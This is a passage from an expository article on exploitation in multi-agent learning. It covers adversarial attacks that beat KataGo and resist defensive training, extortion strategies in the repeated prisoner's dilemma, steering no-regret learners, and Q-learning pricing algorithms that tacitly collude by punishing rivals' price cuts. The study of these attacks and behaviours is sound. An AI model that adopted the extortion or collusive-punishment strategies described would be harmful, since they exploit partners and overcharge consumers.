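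Other results also point to a specific weakness. As the adversary that exploited early passing trained against the strongest version of KataGo, its win rate against an older, weaker version fell to about 22%, although a generally better player should find the weaker version easier to beat. Increasing search beyond 600 visits didn't help the ring-capturing adversary, whereas KataGo keeps getting stronger with more search.

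The weakness is also simple enough for a person to use. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, the strongest available on the server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

KataGo's weights were fixed throughout and only the adversary adapted, so the adversary's success is ordinary exploitation, not evidence of unstable learning. The wins do form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so players that kept learning could cycle through these policies as each adapted to beat the other.

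### Letting KataGo learn

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against versions with this defence, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

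Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had trained on more attack positions. The original adversary's win rate had fallen to 0%, but training the adversary further raised it to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence.

They also tried a more thorough defence, which alternated between the two sides for nine rounds. In each round the defender trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary in 18% of its games, and against itself in the rest. A new adversary then trained against the frozen defender. The table compares the resulting versions of KataGo, each against an adversary trained to beat it. Compute is the adversary's total, as a share of the version's own:

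| Version of KataGo | Adversary's compute | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 10% | 97% | — |
| May 2023 | 13% | 47% | — |
| December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |

The first row shows 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimated that training KataGo took more compute. The win rates of 47% and 75% come from different adversaries, so the increase does not mean that the defences got worse. In February 2024, for example, KataGo's developers added positions from the December adversary's games to the training. That adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3%, but a different adversary still won 75% of its games.

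The hardest test of the nine-round defence was an adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders. Its training started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings, and it found another version of the ring attack. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. More search therefore worked well against this adversary, but the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

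The new adversary used less than 5% as much compute as the defender, but the defender's total includes all of KataGo's original training. By Tseng and colleagues' figures, the nine rounds alone used about 6,600 GPU-days, including the earlier attacks that the defender trained on. The new adversary used 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of that, so the attack still took much less compute than the defence, but the gap is smaller than in the first comparison.

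Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defenders took only 282. That was usually enough for a defender to learn to beat the latest adversary in over 95% of games at 256 visits. The defence also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The June 2022 version won 66% of games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits.

### An arms race that does not go in circles

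The process was unstable in the limited sense that, after nine rounds, each side was still changing in response to the other. But only one side learned at a time, against a frozen opponent, so each half-round was a separate case of exploitation or defence.

In both this arms race and a rock-paper-scissors cycle, whichever side trains last against a frozen opponent tends to win, so freezing one side doesn't show which of the two is happening. Playing against old opponents distinguishes them. Suppose an attacker opens with rock and the two sides take turns choosing the best response. The defender plays paper, the attacker scissors, the defender rock, the attacker paper and the defender scissors. The defender's scissors would now lose to rock, the first move it learned to beat.

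In Go, by contrast, each defender with at least 16 visits could typically beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, and new adversaries generally beat the earlier defenders. Both sides kept their old abilities as they gained new ones.

For the defenders, Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from every earlier round. Without those games, a defender might forget how to stop an old attack, and the arms race could become a cycle. The adversaries' training data did not retain old games, because each round was long enough to replace the previous round's games. Their success against older defenders suggests that the newer attacks use weaknesses that the earlier defenders also had.

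Nine rounds are too few to show whether the process would settle. At one stage it seemed to be slowing down. The first two adversaries progressed to opponents with 1,024 visits, whereas those in rounds five to eight got no further than 64. The ninth adversary then progressed to 512 visits and could beat every defender, including those that had resisted their own adversaries. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attacks had probably stalled because of how the adversaries were trained, and that the defenders were no more robust than the last defender.

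All nine adversaries captured rings. The rings varied in size, position and contents, but these differences matter little to a human defender, and anyone who knows how to stop one of the attacks can almost certainly stop the others. KataGo learned to recognise particular versions of the attack rather than the general pattern.

### Why the weakness persists

One proposed cause is that self-play contains too little variety. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on defences, KataGo's developer writes that rings of this kind are rare in self-play, so the program has too little data to learn them well. Fights around a ring can also vary enormously, depending on such things as its size, the space inside it and the strength of the groups on either side. An adversary probably settles on one or two of the program's many flaws, since it has no incentive to find others. Training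 on one adversary's games would then repair only a few flaws, which fits the experiments well.

A separate attack also fits the idea that KataGo learns from what usually happens. It gets KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in such positions don't change when the version of this rule changes, perhaps because the difference almost never affects the result of ordinary games. At 512 visits, the attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. It works less well against deeper searches, because the mistake becomes clear within two or three moves.

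The other proposed cause is the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails for a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from games against itself and reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

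The original adversary, which had never trained against this program, still won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. A program can therefore have this weakness without using a convolutional network. The test is less informative about how much compute is needed to attack a transformer, because the adversary's total training used more than four times as much compute as the program's.

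Architecture may still affect how serious the weakness is. In the same experiments, a convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that interleaving convolutional and transformer layers significantly lowered the original attack's average success rate from 70.44%. However, KataGo also resisted the original attack after defensive training, and a new adversary trained against the defended version still beat it, so a network that resists an existing attack also needs to be tested against an adversary trained specifically against it.

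KataGo added support for transformers in 2026, but the results above give little reason to expect that this alone will remove the weakness. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month. Their results therefore do not show how well current versions would resist a new adversary.

The evidence that self-play causes the weakness is mostly indirect. The vulnerable programs were all trained this way, and changing the architecture did not remove the weakness. A direct test would keep the network the same and train it against more varied opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods such as PSRO, the population method described earlier, but did not try them. Varied opponents alone may not remove the weakness, since PSRO's policies in Leduc poker were still exploitable.

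They also suggest a defence that updates the program while adversaries are trying to learn its weaknesses. The original adversary needed about a million training games, all against copies of KataGo that did not adapt to it. A defender that learned during those games might repair a flaw before the adversary had learned to use it, though an adversary could also try to influence what the defender learned.

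## Exploiting an opponent that is itself learning

A learner can change its policy every round and still be predictable, because anyone who knows its learning rule can work out the next change. KataGo might therefore be harder to attack if it kept learning, but it could still be exploitable. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always chooses the move that beats the opponent's last one. After the opponent plays rock, this player will play paper, so the opponent should play scissors, then paper, then rock, and keep repeating that sequence. The moves cycle, as they do when two learners adapt to each other, but here the opponent wins every round.

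*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) proves that a player can exploit such an opponent without knowing the rules or seeing any payoffs. The game must be symmetric and zero-sum, and every action must beat at least one other and lose to at least one other. With n actions, the player tries each one once, learns from the replies which actions beat which, and wins every round from n + 2 onwards. Similar methods beat several other rules, including fictitious play. None of these opponents randomise, which makes them much easier to predict.

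### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can influence what a learner ends up doing by rewarding some of its changes and punishing others. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that force a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called these zero-determinant strategies because the derivation sets a determinant to zero. Each strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

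A shorter argument than theirs gives the same relation. Let pᵢ be the player's probability of cooperating after outcome i, let cᵢ be 1 if the player cooperated in that outcome and 0 otherwise, and let vᵢ be the long-run share of rounds with that outcome. The player's cooperation rate in "the next round" must equal the rate in "this round", because both are averages over the same rounds, apart from the first and last. Therefore

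sum of vᵢ × (pᵢ − cᵢ) = 0.

The player controls the differences pᵢ − cᵢ. Suppose that in every outcome the player sets this difference to a × (own payoff) + b × (partner's payoff) + k. The sum then becomes

a × s₁ + b × s₂ + k = 0,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two players' average payoffs. The partner's behaviour affects only the shares vᵢ, and the equation holds for any shares that can arise. A partner therefore cannot escape it by learning, remembering more rounds or changing strategy quickly.

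An extorter uses this to make its own gain over the mutual-defection payoff a fixed multiple of its partner's. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 3, the relation is s₁ − 1 = 3(s₂ − 1). The table shows how to build the strategy. Dividing the fourth column by 26 gives the difference pᵢ − cᵢ, though any divisor of 13 or more also keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.

| Last round: extorter, partner | Extorter's gain over 1 | Partner's gain over 1 | Extorter's gain minus 3 × partner's | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
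|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the partner always defects, the extorter soon defects for good and both earn 1. If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, averaging about 3.73 to the partner's 1.91. The partner can't get more than 1.91, so full cooperation is its best response. Together they earn about 5.64, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation. A greedier extorter would leave the partner closer to 1, with less reason to cooperate.

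Press and Dyson simulated a learner that took small steps to raise its own score against an extorter with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the learner ended at the outcome most favourable to the extorter, which scored 3.94 to the learner's 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens.

Here the exploiter's policy is fixed and the learner loses out by finding the best response to it, whereas in the poker and Go cases the learner exploited a fixed opponent. If the learner stops learning while it still always defects, the extorter earns only 1, but if it stops after it has learned to always cooperate, the extorter keeps earning 3.73 and could earn 5 by always defecting. An active learner would soon go back to defecting, so the extorter could not keep earning 5 against it.

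A partner who understands that they are being extorted can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, in the hope of better terms. Refusing is pointless if the extorter never changes. Results with people fit this reasoning. In the laboratory games of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long enough and the human players knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extorters earned a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them.

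Extortion fails when both players use it. If each player enforces a factor of 3 on the other, both relations can hold only if s₁ = s₂ = 1. Eventually both extorters defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again. In a population where successful strategies spread, extorters would meet each other increasingly often. *The Art of War* cites work by Adami and Hintze showing that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable under evolution, although they can do well if players can recognise each other's type.

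### Learning that anticipates the other player's learning

Press and Dyson worked out their extortion strategies by hand. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave a learner a rule for influencing its opponent, known as LOLA. An ordinary gradient learner, which they call naive, adjusts its policy θ₁ to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if the opponent's policy θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to raise

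V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, predicted on the assumption that the opponent is naive. Because that step depends on θ₁, differentiating this expression adds a term to the ordinary update:

η × (effect of θ₂ on V₁) × (effect of θ₁ on the direction of the opponent's learning),

where η is the size of the predicted step.

In matching pennies, with the players' probabilities of heads again written as 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y, the extra term for the first player is η × 4x × (−4). The update becomes

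x′ = x + h(4y − 16ηx),

so the extra term pulls the player back towards even odds. If both players use the rule with h = η = 0.05, their squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 3.8% a step, whereas under plain gradient ascent it grew by 4%. Foerster and colleagues ran a repeated version in which the players could react to the last round. Over 50 runs, naive learners never ended at the equilibrium, and LOLA learners did so 98.8% of the time.

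The learner that gains this stability earns less than it could against an opponent that isn't learning. Suppose the second player always shows heads 55% of the time. The equation above then settles at x = 0.25, or 75% heads, which earns 0.05 a round, while always showing heads would earn 0.1. The learner stops at 75% because its update accounts for a reaction that this opponent never makes. It therefore fails Bowling and Veloso's requirement of finding the best response to a stationary opponent.

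In the prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one player defects. The average results per round were:

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA, naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA, LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A naive learner paired with a LOLA learner earns less than its partner but more than it would with another naive learner. Pairs of LOLA learners mostly arrived at tit-for-tat. A learner earns more by using LOLA than by learning naively, whichever kind of partner it has.

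A second-order version of LOLA, which assumes its opponent uses LOLA, earned −1.17 against a LOLA learner, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earned. This suggests that learners would not gain from an arms race in which each side anticipates the other's anticipation. However, the test covers only gradient-based rules, and Foerster and colleagues leave open whether a wider search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

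The method also needs a lot of information. In the main experiments, each learner could see the other's policy parameters. In a harder game, two players collected red and blue coins, and each player had a colour and lost 2 points whenever the other took a coin of that colour. LOLA learners took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could see each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from play.

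### Playing against no-regret learners

No-regret rules make a learner's average regret approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight, with the opponent's moves unchanged. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, bounds the average regret of multiplicative weights. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.02 per round. He also shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee vanishing average regret against every opponent.

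In a zero-sum game, low regret protects the learner well, because the opponent gains only what the learner loses. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, study what the opponent can still win, using the example of a penalty taker who knows how a goalkeeper learns. An opponent can make a small gain against the gradient learner in matching pennies. Suppose the learner starts at even odds with h = 0.05. After the opponent shows heads, the learner, who wants the coins to differ, lowers its chance of heads to 40%. The opponent then shows tails and wins 0.2 on average, after which the learner returns to even odds. Alternating heads and tails therefore earns the opponent an average of 0.1 a round.

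A no-regret learner has to take smaller steps in longer games. If its step size is proportional to 1/√T in a game of T rounds, the total gain from alternating grows like √T, so the average gain per round falls toward zero. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that random errors in the learner's payoff estimates need not remove this kind of gain, so noise is not a reliable defence.

When the game is not zero-sum, the opponent can gain much more. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) call the player who plans against the learner the optimiser, and compare its average payoff with the Stackelberg value, the most it could get by publicly committing to one mixture of actions and letting the learner respond optimally. Against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can average as close to this value as it likes, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly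 dominated, meaning that another action or mixture always does at least as well. The optimiser slightly alters the mixture it would have committed to so that the desired reply is strictly the best. The learner can then choose other replies only rarely without building up regret.

Sometimes the optimiser can get more by changing its play over time. The table adapts an example from Deng and colleagues, with the optimiser's payoff first:

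| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, where the optimiser loses 2.

Now suppose the learner always plays whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, which is roughly what multiplicative weights does. The optimiser plays Top for the first half of the game. The learner plays Left, whose total climbs to 0.05T, while Middle's total drops to −0.5T. The optimiser then switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead after another 0.05T rounds, and Right, with a total of 0, leads until Middle catches up at the end of the game. The learner therefore plays Right in 45% of all rounds, and the optimiser earns 2 in each of them, for an average of 0.9 per round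 over the whole game. Replacing the 0.1 in the table with a smaller number brings this average closer to 1.

The learner earns 0 overall, and no single action played in every round would have earned more, so it has no regret. But Middle would have earned 1 in every round where the learner played Right. Swap regret captures this mistake by measuring how much the learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions with another wherever it used that action. Here, swap regret is 0.45 a round. A learner with no swap regret would have moved to Middle in time.

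Deng and colleagues proved that the optimiser cannot average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run if the learner has no swap regret, if the payoffs add up to a constant, or if the learner has only two actions. With two actions, no regret implies no swap regret. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) gives the converse, that if an optimiser can never gain by varying its play, a no-regret learner must also have no swap regret.

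With several learners, having no swap regret individually is not enough to protect them from manipulation. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) designed rules that protect a group of learners who all follow the rules without sharing random numbers. Each learner needs a newly computed Nash equilibrium every round. Collina and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can give the same protection in all games.

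Optimisers face practical limits too. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a nearly optimal plan against common learning rules in games that are not zero-sum, even when the optimiser knows the rule. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) finds that an optimiser who doesn't know the learner's payoffs cannot always learn to steer a no-regret learner.

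Press and Dyson's extorter earns 3.73 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two actions and a Stackelberg value of 1. This is consistent with the results above because extortion works only on a learner that takes into account how its moves affect the partner's later moves. Regret, however, is measured with the opponent's moves held fixed. Against the same moves, defecting always earns at least 1 more than cooperating, so each cooperation adds at least 1 to the learner's regret. A no-regret learner therefore almost stops cooperating. Nobody can extort it, but against the extorter it earns about 1 a round instead of the 1.91 it would earn by cooperating.

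### From extortion to cooperation

In a Google study, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained learners of this more far-sighted kind. Each learner was a small recurrent network that read the history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and chose the next move. Each player scored 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the other player −1. The network's weights stayed fixed during a game, but its behaviour could still adapt to the earlier rounds, which is known as in-context learning.

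Each learner played half of its training games against another learner and half against a random player. Each random player had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. These were drawn afresh from the full range between 0 and 1. Learners received no information about which kind of partner they had.

Weis and colleagues trained the networks with two methods, A2C and predictive policy improvement (PPI). A2C raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. PPI trains the network to predict whole games, uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifts its choices towards moves with better predicted results. With both methods, learners came to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds.

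To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages:

1. They trained a learner against random players only. It learned to work out its partner's policy during a game and to move to the best response.
2. They froze this learner and trained a new one against it. The new one learned to extort it, taking the larger share by exploiting its habit of adapting. The new learner earned about 0.9 a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C.
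3. They trained two extorters against each other. Within each game, each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and the weight updates then reinforced this. The PPI pairs ended up cooperating.

The result in stage 3 is the opposite of what happens when two of Press and Dyson's extorters play each other. Their extorters follow fixed probabilities and can never leave mutual defection. The trained extorters could still respond to pressure, both during a game and through further training, and the profitable response to extortion is to cooperate more.

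In stage 2, the A2C learner's methods looked less like regular extortion. Weis and colleagues suggest it had found a complex adversarial strategy against the particular network it faced, as the Go adversaries did, though the frozen PPI learner may also have been harder to exploit.

Either of two changes to the mixed training led to mutual defection instead. In one, each learner received its random partner's exact probabilities before the game, or a marker if the partner was another learner. In the other, learners trained only against each other. Weis and colleagues conclude that having to infer the partner's policy from play is critical for cooperation.

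The test with labels supports this better, because it leaves the mix of partners unchanged. But labels also let a network develop separate policies for random players and for learners, so what it learns from random players need not affect how it treats other learners. The test therefore doesn't show whether cooperation depends on inference or on having to use the same policy with everyone. The staged experiments are more direct evidence that extortion plays a part.

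### What exploitation costs the pair

The three prisoner's dilemma studies use different payoffs, so the table below puts their results on a common scale. On this scale, 0 is what each player earns from mutual defection and 1 is what each earns from mutual cooperation. The limits for the frozen learners follow from the game's payoffs and from the extorter having taken the larger share.

| Pair | Exploiter or first player | Other player | Average |
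|---|---|---|---|
| Press and Dyson's extorter (factor 3), full cooperator | 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Two of Press and Dyson's extorters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two naive learners | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA learner, naive learner | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Two LOLA learners | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A2C extorter, frozen learner | 1.25 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.88 |
| PPI extorter, frozen learner | 0.9 | below 0.9 | below 0.9 |

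Whether exploitation harms the pair depends on what would have happened otherwise. The extorter and the LOLA learner leave both players better off than mutual defection would, but the pair earns less than under mutual cooperation, and the exploited player bears most or all of that loss. In the example from Deng and colleagues, the optimiser gains 0.9 a round while the learner earns 0, the same as at the Stackelberg outcome, so exploitation does not reduce their combined payoff.

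The table also suggests when exploiters have a reason to cooperate. The LOLA learner scores higher with another LOLA learner (0.96), which can resist exploitation, than with a naive partner (0.72). Press and Dyson's extorter scores 1.36, more than the reward for mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to treat its partner fairly while the partner keeps yielding. When both players put pressure on each other, they cooperated only if each could still adapt to the other.

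### Cooperation that later collapses

When Weis and colleagues repeated stage 3 with A2C, the two extorters first moved towards cooperation, but on some of the five seeds they later fell back into mutual defection. The game and the players had not changed, so the cause must lie in the training. Weis and colleagues attribute the collapses to training instability but do not identify the mechanism.

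These runs contained no random players, so they do not contradict the cooperation that A2C learners reached in the mixed pool. The absence of random players may also explain the collapses. Training against random players continually rewards a network for adapting to its partner. Two extorters that train only against each other could lose the ability to adapt once they cooperate in nearly every game. They would then resemble the learners that trained without random players and ended in defection.

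Alternatively, the networks may have learned when the game ends. A partner cannot punish defection in round 100, so a network that can count rounds will defect there. Its partner then has no reason to cooperate in round 99, and defection can spread to earlier rounds. Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds long enough to prevent this in such small networks. If it happened anyway, defection would have appeared first in the final rounds.

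The collapses show that learners trained with A2C can reach cooperation and then lose it. The two learners may have destabilised each other, or one may have found a way to exploit the other's current policy. Freezing one learner while both still cooperate would help separate these explanations. If the other learner kept training, began to defect and earned more by doing so, exploitation alone could have started the collapse. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so the pair could remain there long after the initial cause had gone.

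## Pricing algorithms that anticipate their rivals

Two players who learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma both gain, and nobody else is involved. But if the players are shops, they cooperate by keeping prices high, so their customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion if the shops manage it without communicating. It can happen even when learning is stable and each shop has learned an excellent policy for its own profit.

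### A rival that copies last period's price

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 2 a unit. In every period, 100 buyers want one unit each and will pay up to 10. They buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. One seller always charges what the other charged in the previous period.

If both sellers start at a price of 10, the one facing the copier earns 50 × 8 = 400 a period by staying there. Undercutting to 9 attracts every buyer and earns 100 × 7 = 700 for one period, but the copier then charges 9 too, and each seller earns 350 a period from then on. Staying at 10 therefore earns more over any span longer than seven periods. At that price the buyers' surplus, the gap between what they would have paid and what they do pay, is 0, compared with 800 if both sellers charged cost.

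Staying at 10 is the best policy if 9 is the only alternative. With more prices to choose from, the seller can exploit the copier's delay by undercutting it several times in a row and then going back to 10 to start again. The table shows long-run averages per period:

| Seller's prices | Seller's profit | Copier's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Always 9 | 350 | 350 | 100 |
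| 9, 8, 7, 10, repeated | 450 | 125 | 225 |
| Always 2 | 0 | 0 | 800 |

If prices can move by as little as one cent, the seller earns about 760 a period by repeatedly undercutting, and the buyers are left with only about 20. The copier now loses as well as the buyers, who lose either way.

Copying is therefore too mild a response to keep both sellers at 10. A rival could do so by charging 2 for the two periods after any undercutting. A seller who undercut would then earn at most 799, by charging 9.99, and nothing in the next two periods. Staying at 10 would earn 1,200 over the same three periods.

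Every row of the table adds up to 800 because all the buyers still buy, so high prices here only move money from buyers to sellers. In most real markets, high prices would also shrink the total, because some customers would stop buying.

### Q-learning sellers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would find such punishments by themselves. Two Q-learners sold similar but not identical products, so a small price cut won only some of the rival's customers. Each program could choose from 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. The competitive level is the equilibrium price in a single period, and the monopoly level maximises the two sellers' combined profit.

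Each program saw only the two prices of the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations with 15 possible prices in each, or 3,375 values to estimate. After each period it updated one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation),

where α is the learning rate and δ is how much next period's profit counts relative to this period's. The programs began by choosing at random and explored less and less. In the main experiment they still picked at random in about 14% of periods after 500,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods.

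They measured the result by the profit gain,

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across all the learning and exploration rates they tried, it lay between 70% and 90%, and in the main experiment it was 85%. In the example above, with cost price as the competitive level, a gain of 85% would mean that both sellers charge 8.80. With three sellers the gain fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

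### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't show why neither seller undercuts the other. To find out, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of pricing programs whose strategies had settled and forced one program to cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most if its rival did not react. Otherwise both programs followed the strategies they had learned.

The rival cut its own price in the next period. Both prices then rose gradually, in most cases returning to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. On average, a forced cut of any size reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3% to 4%.

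The path of prices after a forced cut is better evidence of punishment than their eventual recovery, since any stable system returns to its resting point after a push. When the forced cut was small, both programs charged even less than the forced price before recovering, whereas a system that simply drifts back would not first move further away. The rival's response also hardly depended on the size of the forced cut. From a common starting price of 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. Across settings, the size of this response was strongly correlated with the profit gain (0.76).

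The worrying sign here is that prices recovered after the forced cut, whereas in Kujur's poker experiment it was a collapse. Buyers would have gained permanently if prices had stayed low, but they got only a few cheaper periods before the programs went back to overcharging them. The strategies were fixed during the test, so continued adaptation cannot explain the recovery either.

### Collusion or a failure to learn

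Another explanation for high prices is that the programs have not learned how profitable undercutting would be. Calvano and colleagues take this seriously because an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory of past actions and ignored future profits. Learners without memory can't punish a rival for undercutting, and learners that ignore future profits have no reason to fear punishment.

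*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes several other routes to high prices. Abada and Lambin found that learners with too little memory to make threats can still reach high prices if they experiment too little. Hansen and colleagues showed that two identical programs without any randomness try the same prices at the same time, so neither ever gets data on what happens when it alone is cheaper. Banchio and Mantegazza found that the programs' experiments can become correlated when each program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged.

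Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that their own result is different. Programs without memory made only modest gains. When δ was 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, of which as much as 12 points could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest permitted one. They also checked whether each program's final strategy was a best response to its rival's:

| Prices in the long run | Share of sessions | Profit gain | Both play best responses |
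|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64% | 86% | 67% |
| Cycle of two periods | 24% | 85% | 29% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 79% | 2.5% |
| All sessions | 100% | 85% | 50.5% |

Half of the sessions thus fell short of equilibrium, but the programs lost only 0.2% on average as a result. The sessions that did reach equilibrium had the same profit gain as the rest, 85%. If missed opportunities were keeping prices up, these sessions should have been more competitive.

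The evidence is weaker for markets where a third seller entered and left at random. There, the gain fell below 60%, both sides played best responses in fewer than 10% of sessions, and a sizeable fraction of price cuts would have been profitable. Some of those high prices probably reflect poor learning. The gain also rose slightly again when δ fell below 0.35, which no theory of punishment predicts. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the lower δ made the programs overwrite old information too quickly.

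Another objection is that the programs learn slowly. With middling settings, a session took 850,000 periods to settle, which would be eight years if prices changed every five minutes. The programs began to raise prices much earlier, and a firm could train its program in simulation first. But what a program learns with one rival transfers badly to another. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

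Theory suggests that algorithms can learn to punish rivals under some conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2023) studied learners that repeatedly choose how much to produce, and found that the result depends on the information they act on. If they see only last period's price, and prices are drawn independently each period given total output, they can settle on the competitive equilibrium. With certain richer signals, that equilibrium becomes unstable and small deviations from it grow. In a simulation of such a case, learners that started near the competitive equilibrium moved close to a collusive one, where high output in one state punishes cheating and low output in the other rewards restraint. Instability and exploitation of buyers can therefore both be part of the explanation, since instability at the competitive price can lead sellers to a stable collusive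 one.

Possnig also cites Assad and colleagues, who found that German petrol retailers' margins rose by 28% after a critical mass of firms had adopted pricing algorithms. This evidence comes from a real market, but we cannot tell from margins alone whether the algorithms were punishing rivals' price cuts or had learned poorly.

### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues follow the usual view in economics that collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that two sellers can reach high prices without one, even if neither obviously fails to optimise. The first seller uses a no-regret rule, which over time does at least as well as the best fixed price would have done. The second looks for prices that earn a good profit against that rule, and may ignore the first seller's prices.

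The example with a cost of 2 shows how this works. Let the second seller draw its price at random every period, so that the chance of its price being higher than p is

2.94 / (p − 2)

for any p between 4.94 and 10. It charges exactly 10 in the remaining 37% of periods. The first seller makes a sale only when it is cheaper, so at any price p in this range it earns

100 × (p − 2) × 2.94 / (p − 2) = 294.

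If the first seller cut its price from just under 10 to 7, its chance of selling would rise from 37% to 59%, but the smaller margin would exactly cancel the gain. A slight change to the second seller's mixture makes a price just under 10 the best choice, and a no-regret learner will learn to charge it. The second seller then wins the buyers in the other 63% of periods and also averages a profit of 294. Buyers pay 7.89 on average, and their surplus is 211 instead of 800.

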